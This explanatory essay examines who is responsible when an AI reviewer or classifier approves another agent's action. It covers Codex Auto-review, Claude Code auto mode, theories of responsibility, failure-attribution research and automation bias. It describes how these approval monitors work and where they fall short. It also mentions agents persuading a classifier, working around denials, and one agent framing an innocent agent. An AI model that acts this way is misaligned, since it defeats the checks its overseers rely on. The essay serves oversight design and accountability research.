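# Who is responsible when one AI system approves another's action

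## How one AI system comes to approve another's action

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions such as running commands on a computer, changing files, sending messages or placing orders. The usual safeguard has been to require a person's approval before the agent does anything risky. In 2026 the makers of widely used coding agents began to give that decision to a second AI system, which reads the proposed action and approves or refuses it. This spares people many interruptions, but it also puts one more participant between a harmful action and whoever is responsible for it. People disagree about whether that makes the responsible party easier or harder to identify.

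### Proposal, approval and execution

The process has three steps. One system, the proposer, puts forward a specific action. An approver, which may be a person or another system, allows or refuses it. If the action is allowed, software or machinery carries it out. When a second system uses its own authority to approve an action that another system proposed, the approval is a re-authorization. Many actions skip the second step because somebody has granted a standing permission, which authorizes a whole class of actions in advance, so no one decides on each action individually.

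People and companies are involved in each step. Each system has a developer, the company that built it, and the proposer and approver may have different developers. The deployer is the organisation that puts the systems to work and sets their permissions. There is usually also a user, who asked for something. If an accident harms someone, that person may never have dealt with any of the others.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs an ordering agent from one developer and a checking agent from another. The hospital is the deployer, and the user is a physician who asks the ordering agent to prepare a patient's prescription. The correct dose is 5 mg, but the ordering agent proposes 50 mg. The checking agent approves the order, an automated cabinet dispenses the drug, and the patient takes it and is injured. Much of the argument about who should be held responsible depends on details this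 example leaves open, such as whether the checking agent could see the patient's chart or only the order, what its developer had told the hospital about its limits, and whether a pharmacist had any chance to step in.

Real systems often have more links than the hospital does. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a chain that runs from user to agent to skill (an add-on ability) to tool to outside service, possibly with a human approval in between. In its example, one agent delegates a task to another, which calls a service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task, so a reader can see what executed the action but not where it came from.

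### Four kinds of approver

The simplest approver is a fixed rule, such as no order above 20 mg or no deletion outside a given folder. It checks the action against a list or a limit and always gives the same answer for the same action. A person wrote the rule, so a person decided in advance all the cases it covers.

A classifier is a model whose only task is to sort actions into those to allow and those to block. It can handle cases that nobody listed, but its verdict depends on the material its designers give it, and it may return little explanation.

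A reviewer agent is a model with written instructions and some ability to look things up before it decides. It can return reasons along with its verdict.

Unlike these, the managing agent does more than approve. It hands out tasks to subordinate agents and adopts the plans they send back, so it has a stake in getting the task done. Its approval may also involve no review. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature, off by default, in which a lead agent directs several "teammates". A teammate required to plan before acting sends its plan to the lead for approval, and the software approves it as soon as the request arrives, "without the lead reviewing it". The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks, so some protection remains. But a reader who knew only that the plan was approved would wrongly conclude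 that the lead had examined it.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox: the surrounding software limits which folders it can write to and, in the default mode, gives it no network access. Until April 2026 its users could either approve each step beyond those limits or switch the limits off. Auto-review added a third choice. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, gives this sequence:

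1. The main agent works inside the sandbox. Nothing reviews actions that the sandbox already allows.
2. When the agent needs to cross the boundary, for instance to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere on the machine, it makes an escalation request.
3. Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of pausing for the user. The reviewer gets the exact action and a compact transcript, which includes the user's messages and relevant tool outputs but leaves out the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does.
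4. The reviewer approves or denies the action and returns its reasons.
5. An approved action runs. After a denial, the main agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user.
6. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn, Codex aborts the turn.

A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy does not let users overrule that type of denial.

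Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue for a separate reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They write that OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They argue that a model with the narrower job of judging the request is easier to evaluate and improve. In their illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Of the seven it refused, four ended with the agent finding a safer path and three with a question to the user.

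Under this design, most actions run on standing permission, so if one of them does harm, no human or AI reviewer will have considered it. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it changes who answers requests but not which actions need approval. Several parties can write the standard that the reviewer applies. OpenAI supplies a default policy, a company can replace part of it, and an individual user can set a local policy unless the company's settings take precedence. A bad approval may therefore result from the model, OpenAI's wording or the customer's wording. OpenAI also lists Auto-review among the controls it combines to run its own persistent agents.

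### Claude Code auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier's. Anthropic's announcement says that each tool call (a request by the model to run a command or use another program) goes through the classifier, but its current documentation says that some calls never reach it. If the user or the organisation has written a rule that allows or denies the action, or requires a prompt, that rule is applied first and normally settles it. Next, the software lets through read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. On entering auto mode, Claude Code also sets aside allow rules so broad that they would let arbitrary code run without review.

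The classifier works from less material than the Codex reviewer. It sees the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups, but not what the tools returned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the designers also removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. As first built, the classifier made a fast yes-or-no judgement that erred toward blocking, then reasoned at length only about the actions it had flagged. Because its input is restricted, the classifier sometimes cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a query or made it up. Similarly, a hospital checker that saw the order but not the chart could not tell where a dose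 of 50 mg came from.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule, and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user for approval. In an unattended run with no way to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues. A user can clear many blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the message must name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action.

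Delegation makes it harder to tell what the user authorised. When one agent starts another, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so the task looks fully authorised from inside the second agent's session. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the task before the second agent starts, while the record still shows that an agent chose it. The classifier then checks the second agent's actions as they come up and its final report.

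Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) made this the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, and later versions extended it to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. The company argued that manual approval had become a habit because users accepted 97% of permission prompts. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Both companies have published catch rates, the share of harmful proposals that an approver refuses, and neither presents its approver as a guarantee.

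### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsibility" covers several things, which can fall on different parties. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish them using a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the losses.

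The captain has causal responsibility, because any explanation of the wreck must include the drinking. The captain also has role responsibility, because the post carries a duty to foresee and prevent certain harms. Moral responsibility, on this account, requires both of these and capacity, which means that the person was able to govern the action and had access to the relevant facts. It is fair to ask a morally responsible person for their reasons, and that person owes others an answer. Legal responsibility depends on the law's own tests, under which the employer had to pay for the wreck even though it was not steering the ship.

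An AI approver can be part of the cause of a harm, but whether it can be held to account is a separate question. Rubel and colleagues think that resentment and admiration do not fit machines, and that the search for moral responsibility has to continue to the people and companies behind the system. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about large organisations, argues that an executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By that standard, the hospital could be to blame without having imagined a 50 mg order, provided that it had reason to expect tenfold dosing errors and took no reasonable precaution against them.

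The duty to correct concerns preventing future harm. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls his version "prospective design responsibility". Under it, an organisation names particular people who must monitor its structure and change it, or recommend changes, when they find faults. They need enough independence to resist pressure and enough knowledge to see patterns before these cause harm. They can hold this duty even if they did not cause an earlier accident, and they will be to blame if their neglect of it leads to another.

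### Concentration, laundering and many hands

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues from the order of events that approval makes one identifiable party answerable for the action. A language model recommends a step, and the agent software downstream of it accepts the recommendation and activates the tools. Since the agent could have rejected the step, the paper calls it "a clear focal point for ultimate responsibility", as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer. In the hospital case, this points to the company that built the checking agent. But the agent may not have had the information to refuse just because it came last, and the hospital, not the developer, decided what would happen after an approval.

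*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the concentration of responsibility as something the parties have to arrange. It warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains of delegation, where no user can reasonably audit the tenth agent. It proposes "liability firebreaks", points fixed by contract at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Claude Code's return to manual prompts after repeated blocks resembles the halt, but an agent giving an ordinary approval neither takes on that liability nor stops to ask the human.

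Without such an arrangement, responsibility may become hard to assign. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), named this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds the same pattern where AI agents trigger one another's behaviour and responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. An approver adds another contributor, and the problem can arise even if everyone acts in good faith.

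Laundering is the rival claim to concentration, and it does involve a wrong. The approval makes an action look independently checked, and those behind it escape blame. Rubel and colleagues give the idea a definition with five conditions, all of which must hold. A person or organisation launders its agency when:

1. it is morally responsible for some domain;
2. it ensures that another process, person or entity has some causal responsibility there;
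3. it ascribes morally relevant qualities to what that other party does, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. it thereby obscures the extent of its own causal role; and
5. it consequently fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

Their example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she hands the decision to a committee of people she knows will vote for abolition, then tells those who complain that the committee decided. In a second version, the chair again knows how the vote will go, because almost everyone opposes the subject, but she appoints the committee because she is sincerely committed to democratic governance. This is ordinary delegation, and although she owes an account of why she set up the committee, she can give a truthful one. The vote is the same in both versions, so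 we cannot tell from the outcome of a check alone whether somebody used it to launder a decision.

Unlike the scheming chair, the hospital did not know that the checker would pass the 50 mg order, but the definition of laundering does not require that knowledge. In discussing Facebook, whose automated system offered advertisers antisemitic audience categories, Rubel and colleagues argue that a merely negligent company still launders whatever responsibility it has if it points to the algorithm instead of explaining why it built and ran the system with so little supervision. They reply similarly to the "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias's proposal that nobody may be responsible when a learning machine acts in ways nobody could predict. They leave open whether such gaps exist, but observe that a manufacturer can invoke one to avoid accounting for its actions.

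Rubel and colleagues also describe a use of an algorithm that passes their test. In the Loomis case, a Wisconsin judge consulted a commercial risk score when sentencing a man, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons that supported it. If the judge had written only that he agreed with the score, they say, that would have been laundering, even if he had deliberated carefully. Likewise, the hospital would have to explain why it trusted that checker with that drug and what it knew at the time about the errors the checker was likely to miss. It would not be enough to say that the checking agent approved the action.

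## Working out what each system contributed to the harm

An investigator has to find out which events caused the patient's injury before deciding who should answer for it. Investigators can partly settle this question, called causal responsibility, by calculation.

### The "but for" test

The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a given event. If the ordering agent had proposed 5 mg, the checking agent would have had nothing dangerous to approve, and if the checking agent had refused the 50 mg order, the cabinet would not have dispensed it. The injury needed both the proposal and the approval, so each is a full cause. The ordering agent's developer may be right that the checker should have caught the error, and the checking agent's developer may be right that its product did not invent the dose, but both systems still caused the injury.

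Many events pass this test, including the physician's request and the hospital's decision to let an approval open the cabinet. The test shows which events made a difference, but not which of them involved a mistake.

The answer also depends on what would have happened after a refusal. If the ordering agent would have sent the same order again and the checker would have approved it the second time, the patient would have been injured anyway, so the first approval fails the but-for test. The rules on what follows a refusal therefore affect the finding on causation. For example, Codex's instruction against workarounds gives an investigator some reason to think that a refusal would have stopped the action.

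The test gives the wrong answer when a harm has a backup cause. For example, two ordering agents might each send a 50 mg order to a cabinet that fills whichever arrives first and cancels the duplicate. Without the first order, the cabinet would have filled the second, so under this test the order that hurt the patient doesn't count as a cause. Similarly, if a committee approves something by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, so none of the votes counts as a cause.

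In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern handle both cases with a broader definition of cause that Halpern had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An event can count as a cause if the outcome would depend on it if certain other facts were different. If five of the other committee members had voted no, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining yes vote would have been decisive, so each of the 11 votes is a cause. A further condition rules out the cancelled duplicate, because its effect never reached the patient.

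### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern then use the contingency to define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the least number of other changes that would make that party's choice decisive. If the choice is already decisive, k is 0 and the degree is 1. A party that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

With one checking agent that can veto an order, the proposal and the approval each have a degree of 1. Now suppose the hospital adds two more checkers, any of the three can veto, and all three approve the 50 mg order. Each could have stopped it alone, with nothing else changed, so each still has a degree of 1. A majority vote gives a different result. If 11 checkers vote and all approve, five others would have to change their votes before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each checker has a degree of 1/6. The same formula covers other arrangements:

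| How the reviewers decide | What they did | Degree of each reviewer that approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with a veto | Approved | 1 |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | All approved | 1 |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 3–0 | 1/2 |
| Eleven reviewers, majority vote | 11–0 | 1/6 |
| Eleven reviewers, majority vote | 6–5 | 1 |
| Three reviewers, any one approval is enough | All approved | 1/3 |

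The proposer has a degree of 1 in every row, because without the proposal there would have been nothing to approve.

Adding reviewers therefore dilutes responsibility when they vote, but not when each has a veto. A deployer that wants every reviewer to remain fully responsible in this sense should give each one a veto. In a large voting panel, each member has only a small degree of responsibility for a unanimous mistake. Of the arrangements in the table, requiring only one approval dilutes responsibility the most for a given number of reviewers.

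The degree of responsibility depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later restatement of the theory, describes one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who has one. If the larger voter may split its votes, the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, since an even split would make the single vote decisive. If the larger voter must vote as a block, the single vote can never matter and the degree is 0. Approval rules raise the same problem. A fixed rule that blocks orders above 100 mg could not have blocked one for 50 mg. An analyst who takes the limit as given will find that the rule contributed nothing, while one who treats the limit as a choice will find that whoever set it at 100 mg instead of 20 mg is a cause of the injury.

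The calculation so far assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame to account for what a party knew when it acted. It is the party's expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks every rifle is equally likely to be loaded, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

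If a human reviewer who sees only the order thinks there is a 2% chance that the dose is dangerous, the reviewer's degree of blame for approving it is 0.02. If the reviewer had opened the chart, the estimated chance would have been close to 100% and the degree of blame close to 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who was unaware of a drug's side effects, and observe that a lawyer would argue from what the doctor should have known. Their formula works with either state of knowledge but provides no rule for choosing between them. They also acknowledge that it leaves out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, both of which matter to moral responsibility.

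### Methods that divide a fixed total

Other methods divide responsibility into shares that add up to one. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes "accountability weights" for chains of delegation. Each handoff has a delegation degree between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of decision authority it transfers. An agent's weight is the authority it received times the fraction it kept, and the last agent keeps everything it receives.

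If a coordinator delegates to a planner with degree 0.9, and the planner delegates to a worker with degree 0.8, the planner's weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18 and the worker's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. These add up to 0.90, although Sun claims in a lemma that the weights always sum to one. The proof is wrong because its terms cancel to leave the first delegation degree, here 0.9, not 1. The missing 0.1 matches the authority that the coordinator kept for itself, but Sun defines no weight for the coordinator, so the party that started the chain bears no accountability. Giving the coordinator a weight of one minus the first degree would make the lemma true.

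When the total is fixed, a new layer can gain a share only if another agent loses some of its own. Suppose the coordinator delegates 0.9 to a new dispatcher, which passes nine-tenths of that to the planner. The dispatcher's weight is 0.09, the planner's falls from 0.18 to 0.162 and the worker's from 0.72 to 0.648. A layer added below the worker reduces only the worker's weight. If the worker delegates to an assistant with degree 0.8, the worker drops to 0.144, the assistant gets 0.576 and the planner keeps its 0.18. An agent that passes on everything it receives has a weight of zero, even if it could easily have stopped the action. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, that agent would have a degree of responsibility of 1. Sun also gives a proof that no single agent can bear full accountability if every delegation degree is below 1, and presents the weights as a tool for attributing responsibility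 after an incident. This version of the paper contains no experiments.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, also divides a fixed total. Each party's share is the average difference it makes when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join. When the harm could not happen without every party, the shares are equal, so a proposer and one approver get 1/2 each. With three approvers who each hold a veto, all four parties get 1/4. The hospital could therefore halve the ordering agent's share by adding two checkers that approve everything, even if the ordering agent behaved the same way.

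A fixed total makes sense for compensation, because the patient should not collect twice for the same loss, and tort law has rules for dividing damages. But dividing a fixed total is a poor way to find out who could have prevented the injury, because several parties may each have been able to prevent it.

### How well automated attribution works

These calculations assume that somebody has already worked out which step did what. Because the record of an agent run can be long, researchers have tried to write programs that read the record of a failed run and name the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. The starting point was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs labelled by experts. According to *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), the language models used as judges in that work named the correct agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the correct step in at most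 14.2%. In more recent tests on the same runs, *DeFA* (2026) reports 41–47% for the agent and 22–27% for the step when a model judges the record step by step. If an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct, the step figure rises to about 60%.

Results are far better on failures that researchers created deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then injecting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only errors that changed the outcome from success to failure, so each labelled cause has been tested. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to rank the steps in a record by their wording. The model found the exact step in 90.86% of the benchmark's text runs. After retraining on TraceElephant, a benchmark of failures that occurred naturally,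 the same method found it in 27.06%, which was still better than two rival methods. Part of the gap may arise because the natural runs have about 27 candidate steps each, compared with about six in the injected runs, and because there were far fewer natural runs to learn from. The lower figure is still the better guide for the hospital, which would be dealing with a natural failure.

The benchmarks also use different rules for deciding which agent to label as the culprit. Who&When labels the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which in the hospital case is the ordering agent's 50 mg proposal. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TraceElephant, instead labels the verifier's step if the verifier was supposed to catch the error and missed it, because the run could still have been rescued until then. A program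 that blamed the hospital's checking agent would therefore be wrong under the first rule and right under the second, although the injury depended on both agents. Such cases are common. Du and Chen report that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labelled the culprit.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts disagree too. Three experts independently labeled 289 failed runs and differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that models scored low on earlier benchmarks because the benchmarks demanded a single culprit, not because the models were weak. When the researchers sampled a model's answer several times, the answers matched the range of expert opinion well. These results are a good reason to distrust single labels,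 but a model's agreement with people who have read the same record does not establish what caused the failure.

Fuller records make errors easier to trace. When Chen and colleagues gave a model the complete record, including what each agent had been shown, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Rerunning the system from the suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%. In all these tests the model also had the correct answer to the task, and scores were lower without it.

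It also helps to examine how each agent used the information it received. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the answer to a question, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake persisted to the end. The paper's method checks selected handoffs and distinguishes an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on or repairs it. It treats accepting information without verifying it as a possible way of introducing an error, so an approver that accepted the 50 mg order without checking it might be found to have introduced the error, not just passed it on. On 1,228 failed runs, the method's step accuracy was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points higher than that of a model that judged the whole record at once.

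In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to relying on finished transcripts at all, because a reader cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the system to an earlier moment, change one thing and let it continue. In the hospital case, this would mean restarting just before the approval, making the checker refuse, and seeing whether the ordering agent corrected the dose or sent 50 mg again.

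They also ask researchers to measure whether the restored system behaves like the original. In their test, which involved no language model, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored each several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring that too removed the differences. None of the differences changed the final grade, so it is unclear how often such errors would lead an investigator to the wrong conclusion.

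### Audita

Audita, Du and Chen's system, combines degrees of responsibility with reruns and a list of each party's duties. It works from a signed record in which each message lists the earlier messages it was based on. The operator defines the bad outcome as a condition that software can test, such as a robot coming too close to a worker, and Audita traces the messages that led to it. A step called the production gate discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as the hospital's cancelled duplicate order. Audita grades the remaining possible causes with a version of Chockler and Halpern's formula. Failure to take a required action, such as sending a halt command, can also count as a cause. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the incident without it and checks that the risk of harm falls.

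The degrees don't have to add up to 1. In the hospital case, the proposal and the approval would each get 1. If two orders had both reached the patient and either alone was enough to cause the injury, each order would get 1/2.

Audita then checks whether each party breached a duty, and it finds a party culpable only if it did so and also helped cause the harm. If the hospital had registered a duty for the checking agent to compare every dose with the patient's chart, approving 50 mg would be a breach. If the agent's only duty was to confirm that the pharmacy stocked the drug, it would be a cause of the injury but not culpable, and the hospital would have to explain why it had set such a narrow duty. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of incidents.

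The duty requirement also protects innocent agents from being framed. A malicious agent can make its harmful action depend on a certain message from an innocent agent, so that the message really is a cause of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks of this kind, the framed agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. Three solvers worked on each problem, and an aggregator combined their answers under a declared rule. The researchers injected faults, and 138 of the 145 resulting failures were caused jointly by a solver that made an error and an aggregator that would have prevented the failure had it done its duty. Their positions are much like those of a proposer and an approver, and a method that names a single culprit must leave one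 of them out. The researchers scored each method by how far its reported degrees of responsibility were from the true ones. Without access to the correct answers, Audita had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language-model judge. Audita's error was 0.408 without its duty layer. The comparison somewhat favours Audita because the "true" degrees follow the same theory of duty and causation that it uses. On the smallest model tested, the Shapley value did better, with an error of 0.041 against Audita's 0.111.

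CulpaBench, the researchers' second test, consists of simulated factory incidents whose causal patterns come from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's error was zero on all five patterns, while the best language-model judges averaged 0.303. In 300 accidents where nobody was to blame, Audita named no culprit, but the judges named one every time, although they were told they could answer "NONE". In another 74 incidents, a worker was struck during maintenance because nobody had issued the required halt. Audita correctly blamed only that omission. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the researchers listed the party responsible for issuing the halt as a candidate. Audita achieved its perfect scores in a simulated world that it could rerun exactly, which is much easier than investigating a real accident.

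Du and Chen acknowledge that the method needs exact reruns, which require fixed model weights and software that behaves identically each time. The agents must also influence one another only through the recorded channel, and nobody can have stolen their signing keys. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not assign anyone too much blame. Computation doubles with each additional candidate cause, so one second is enough for only about eight. Even with unlimited computation, if an agent can follow every duty and still make an honest mistake, an auditor that works only from the record cannot both clear all dutiful conduct and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

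Many deployers use models that run on a developer's servers, where exact reruns may not be possible. Audita would then repeat the approval step many times and estimate, with a margin of error, how much a refusal would have reduced the risk of injury. The hospital would lose most of Audita's benefit if it had kept only an ordinary text log. On the original Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the 41–51% that language-model judges achieved.

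## Testing whether the approval was a real check

Rerunning the hospital incident could show that a refusal would have prevented the injury, but not how likely the checking agent was to refuse. An agent that approves every order will approve a 50 mg dose as readily as a 5 mg one. An approver is a real check only if it refuses harmful proposals more often than harmless ones.

Testing whether the approval was a real check requires both the approver's catch rate, which is the share of unacceptable proposals it refuses, and its false-block rate, which is the share of acceptable proposals it refuses. The catch rate alone isn't enough, because an approver that refused everything would have a perfect one.

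### What a 99% approval rate shows

In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. A rate that high could come from rubber-stamping or from careful review of mostly harmless requests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse exactly those 100 and approve the other 99%. A reviewer that refused 1% of requests at random would also approve 99%, but on average it would catch only one of the 100 harmful requests.

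A low approval rate can also mislead. An approver that refuses 20% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones looks strict, but its decisions give no indication of which requests are harmful. If 1 in 100 requests is harmful, 1 in 100 of those it approves will be harmful too. An approver that misses 17% of harmful requests and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would reduce that proportion to about 1 in 580.

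To tell these approvers apart, the deployer needs cases where it already knows the right answer. In a seeded test, it inserts proposals it knows to be harmful and counts how many the approver refuses. A small test cannot establish that the miss rate is low. If an approver catches all n seeded cases, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3/n. A clean result on 50 cases is therefore compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

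### People who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, call it "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's instruction without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. A pharmacist who approved the 50 mg order without looking at the chart, because the ordering agent had proposed it, would make an error of commission.

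Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84, but they were much worse at catching the aid's mistakes, which is the job of someone who approves a machine's proposals.

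BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar pattern in a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

The largest test of human approval for coding agents comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so people might be more careful in their real jobs. Low stakes are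 a less likely explanation for the decline within sessions, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but plans may also deserve rejection more often, and the two rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

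### When accountability improves checking

An organisation may try to solve this problem by telling reviewers that they are responsible for the result, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

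*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment with a more encouraging result. In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. In hiring research that BrainFacts describes, however, reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

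In Skitka's experiments, explaining how checking fails worked better than telling people to check. On average, students followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions when told they could verify the aid's instructions, 3.31 when told they must, and 2.59 when told that people tend to rely on such aids too much and make two specific kinds of error. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

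Research on teams may explain the mixed results. People put in less effort when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual contribution. Naming a reviewer on a form does little to change this if nobody finds out what the reviewer missed. Seeded tests would change it, because the deployer would know which harmful proposals each reviewer had approved. The hospital would also have to give its pharmacist the chart and enough time to read it, because even an accountable reviewer can't catch errors that only the chart would reveal.

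### When a second checker relaxes

Skitka found no benefit from adding a second person. In this experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring the instruments. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner did not significantly change either figure. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment therefore does not rule out a benefit from a partner who only checks, though many real second reviewers also have other work to do.

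The order of the checks matters too. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) discusses an earlier study in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. Second inspectors who could see that the first made almost no mistakes gradually checked less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

Cymek and colleagues then replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for 96 defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which the robot had apparently marked the defects it found. The robot was right for the first three quarters of the experiment, then missed five defects in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, while students working after the robot found 3.30.

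The inspectors were still useful, since they found about two-thirds of the defects the robot had missed. But an average of 1.70 defects got past both checks, more than twice the 0.77 that would have remained if the inspectors had searched as well as the people working alone. The statistical evidence is modest, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.06.

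The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of each board they uncovered. They also rated their own effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working after the robot looked at the boards without fully processing what they saw. If so, a log showing that a pharmacist had the chart open for 11 seconds would not establish that the pharmacist had checked the dose.

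### What the companies found

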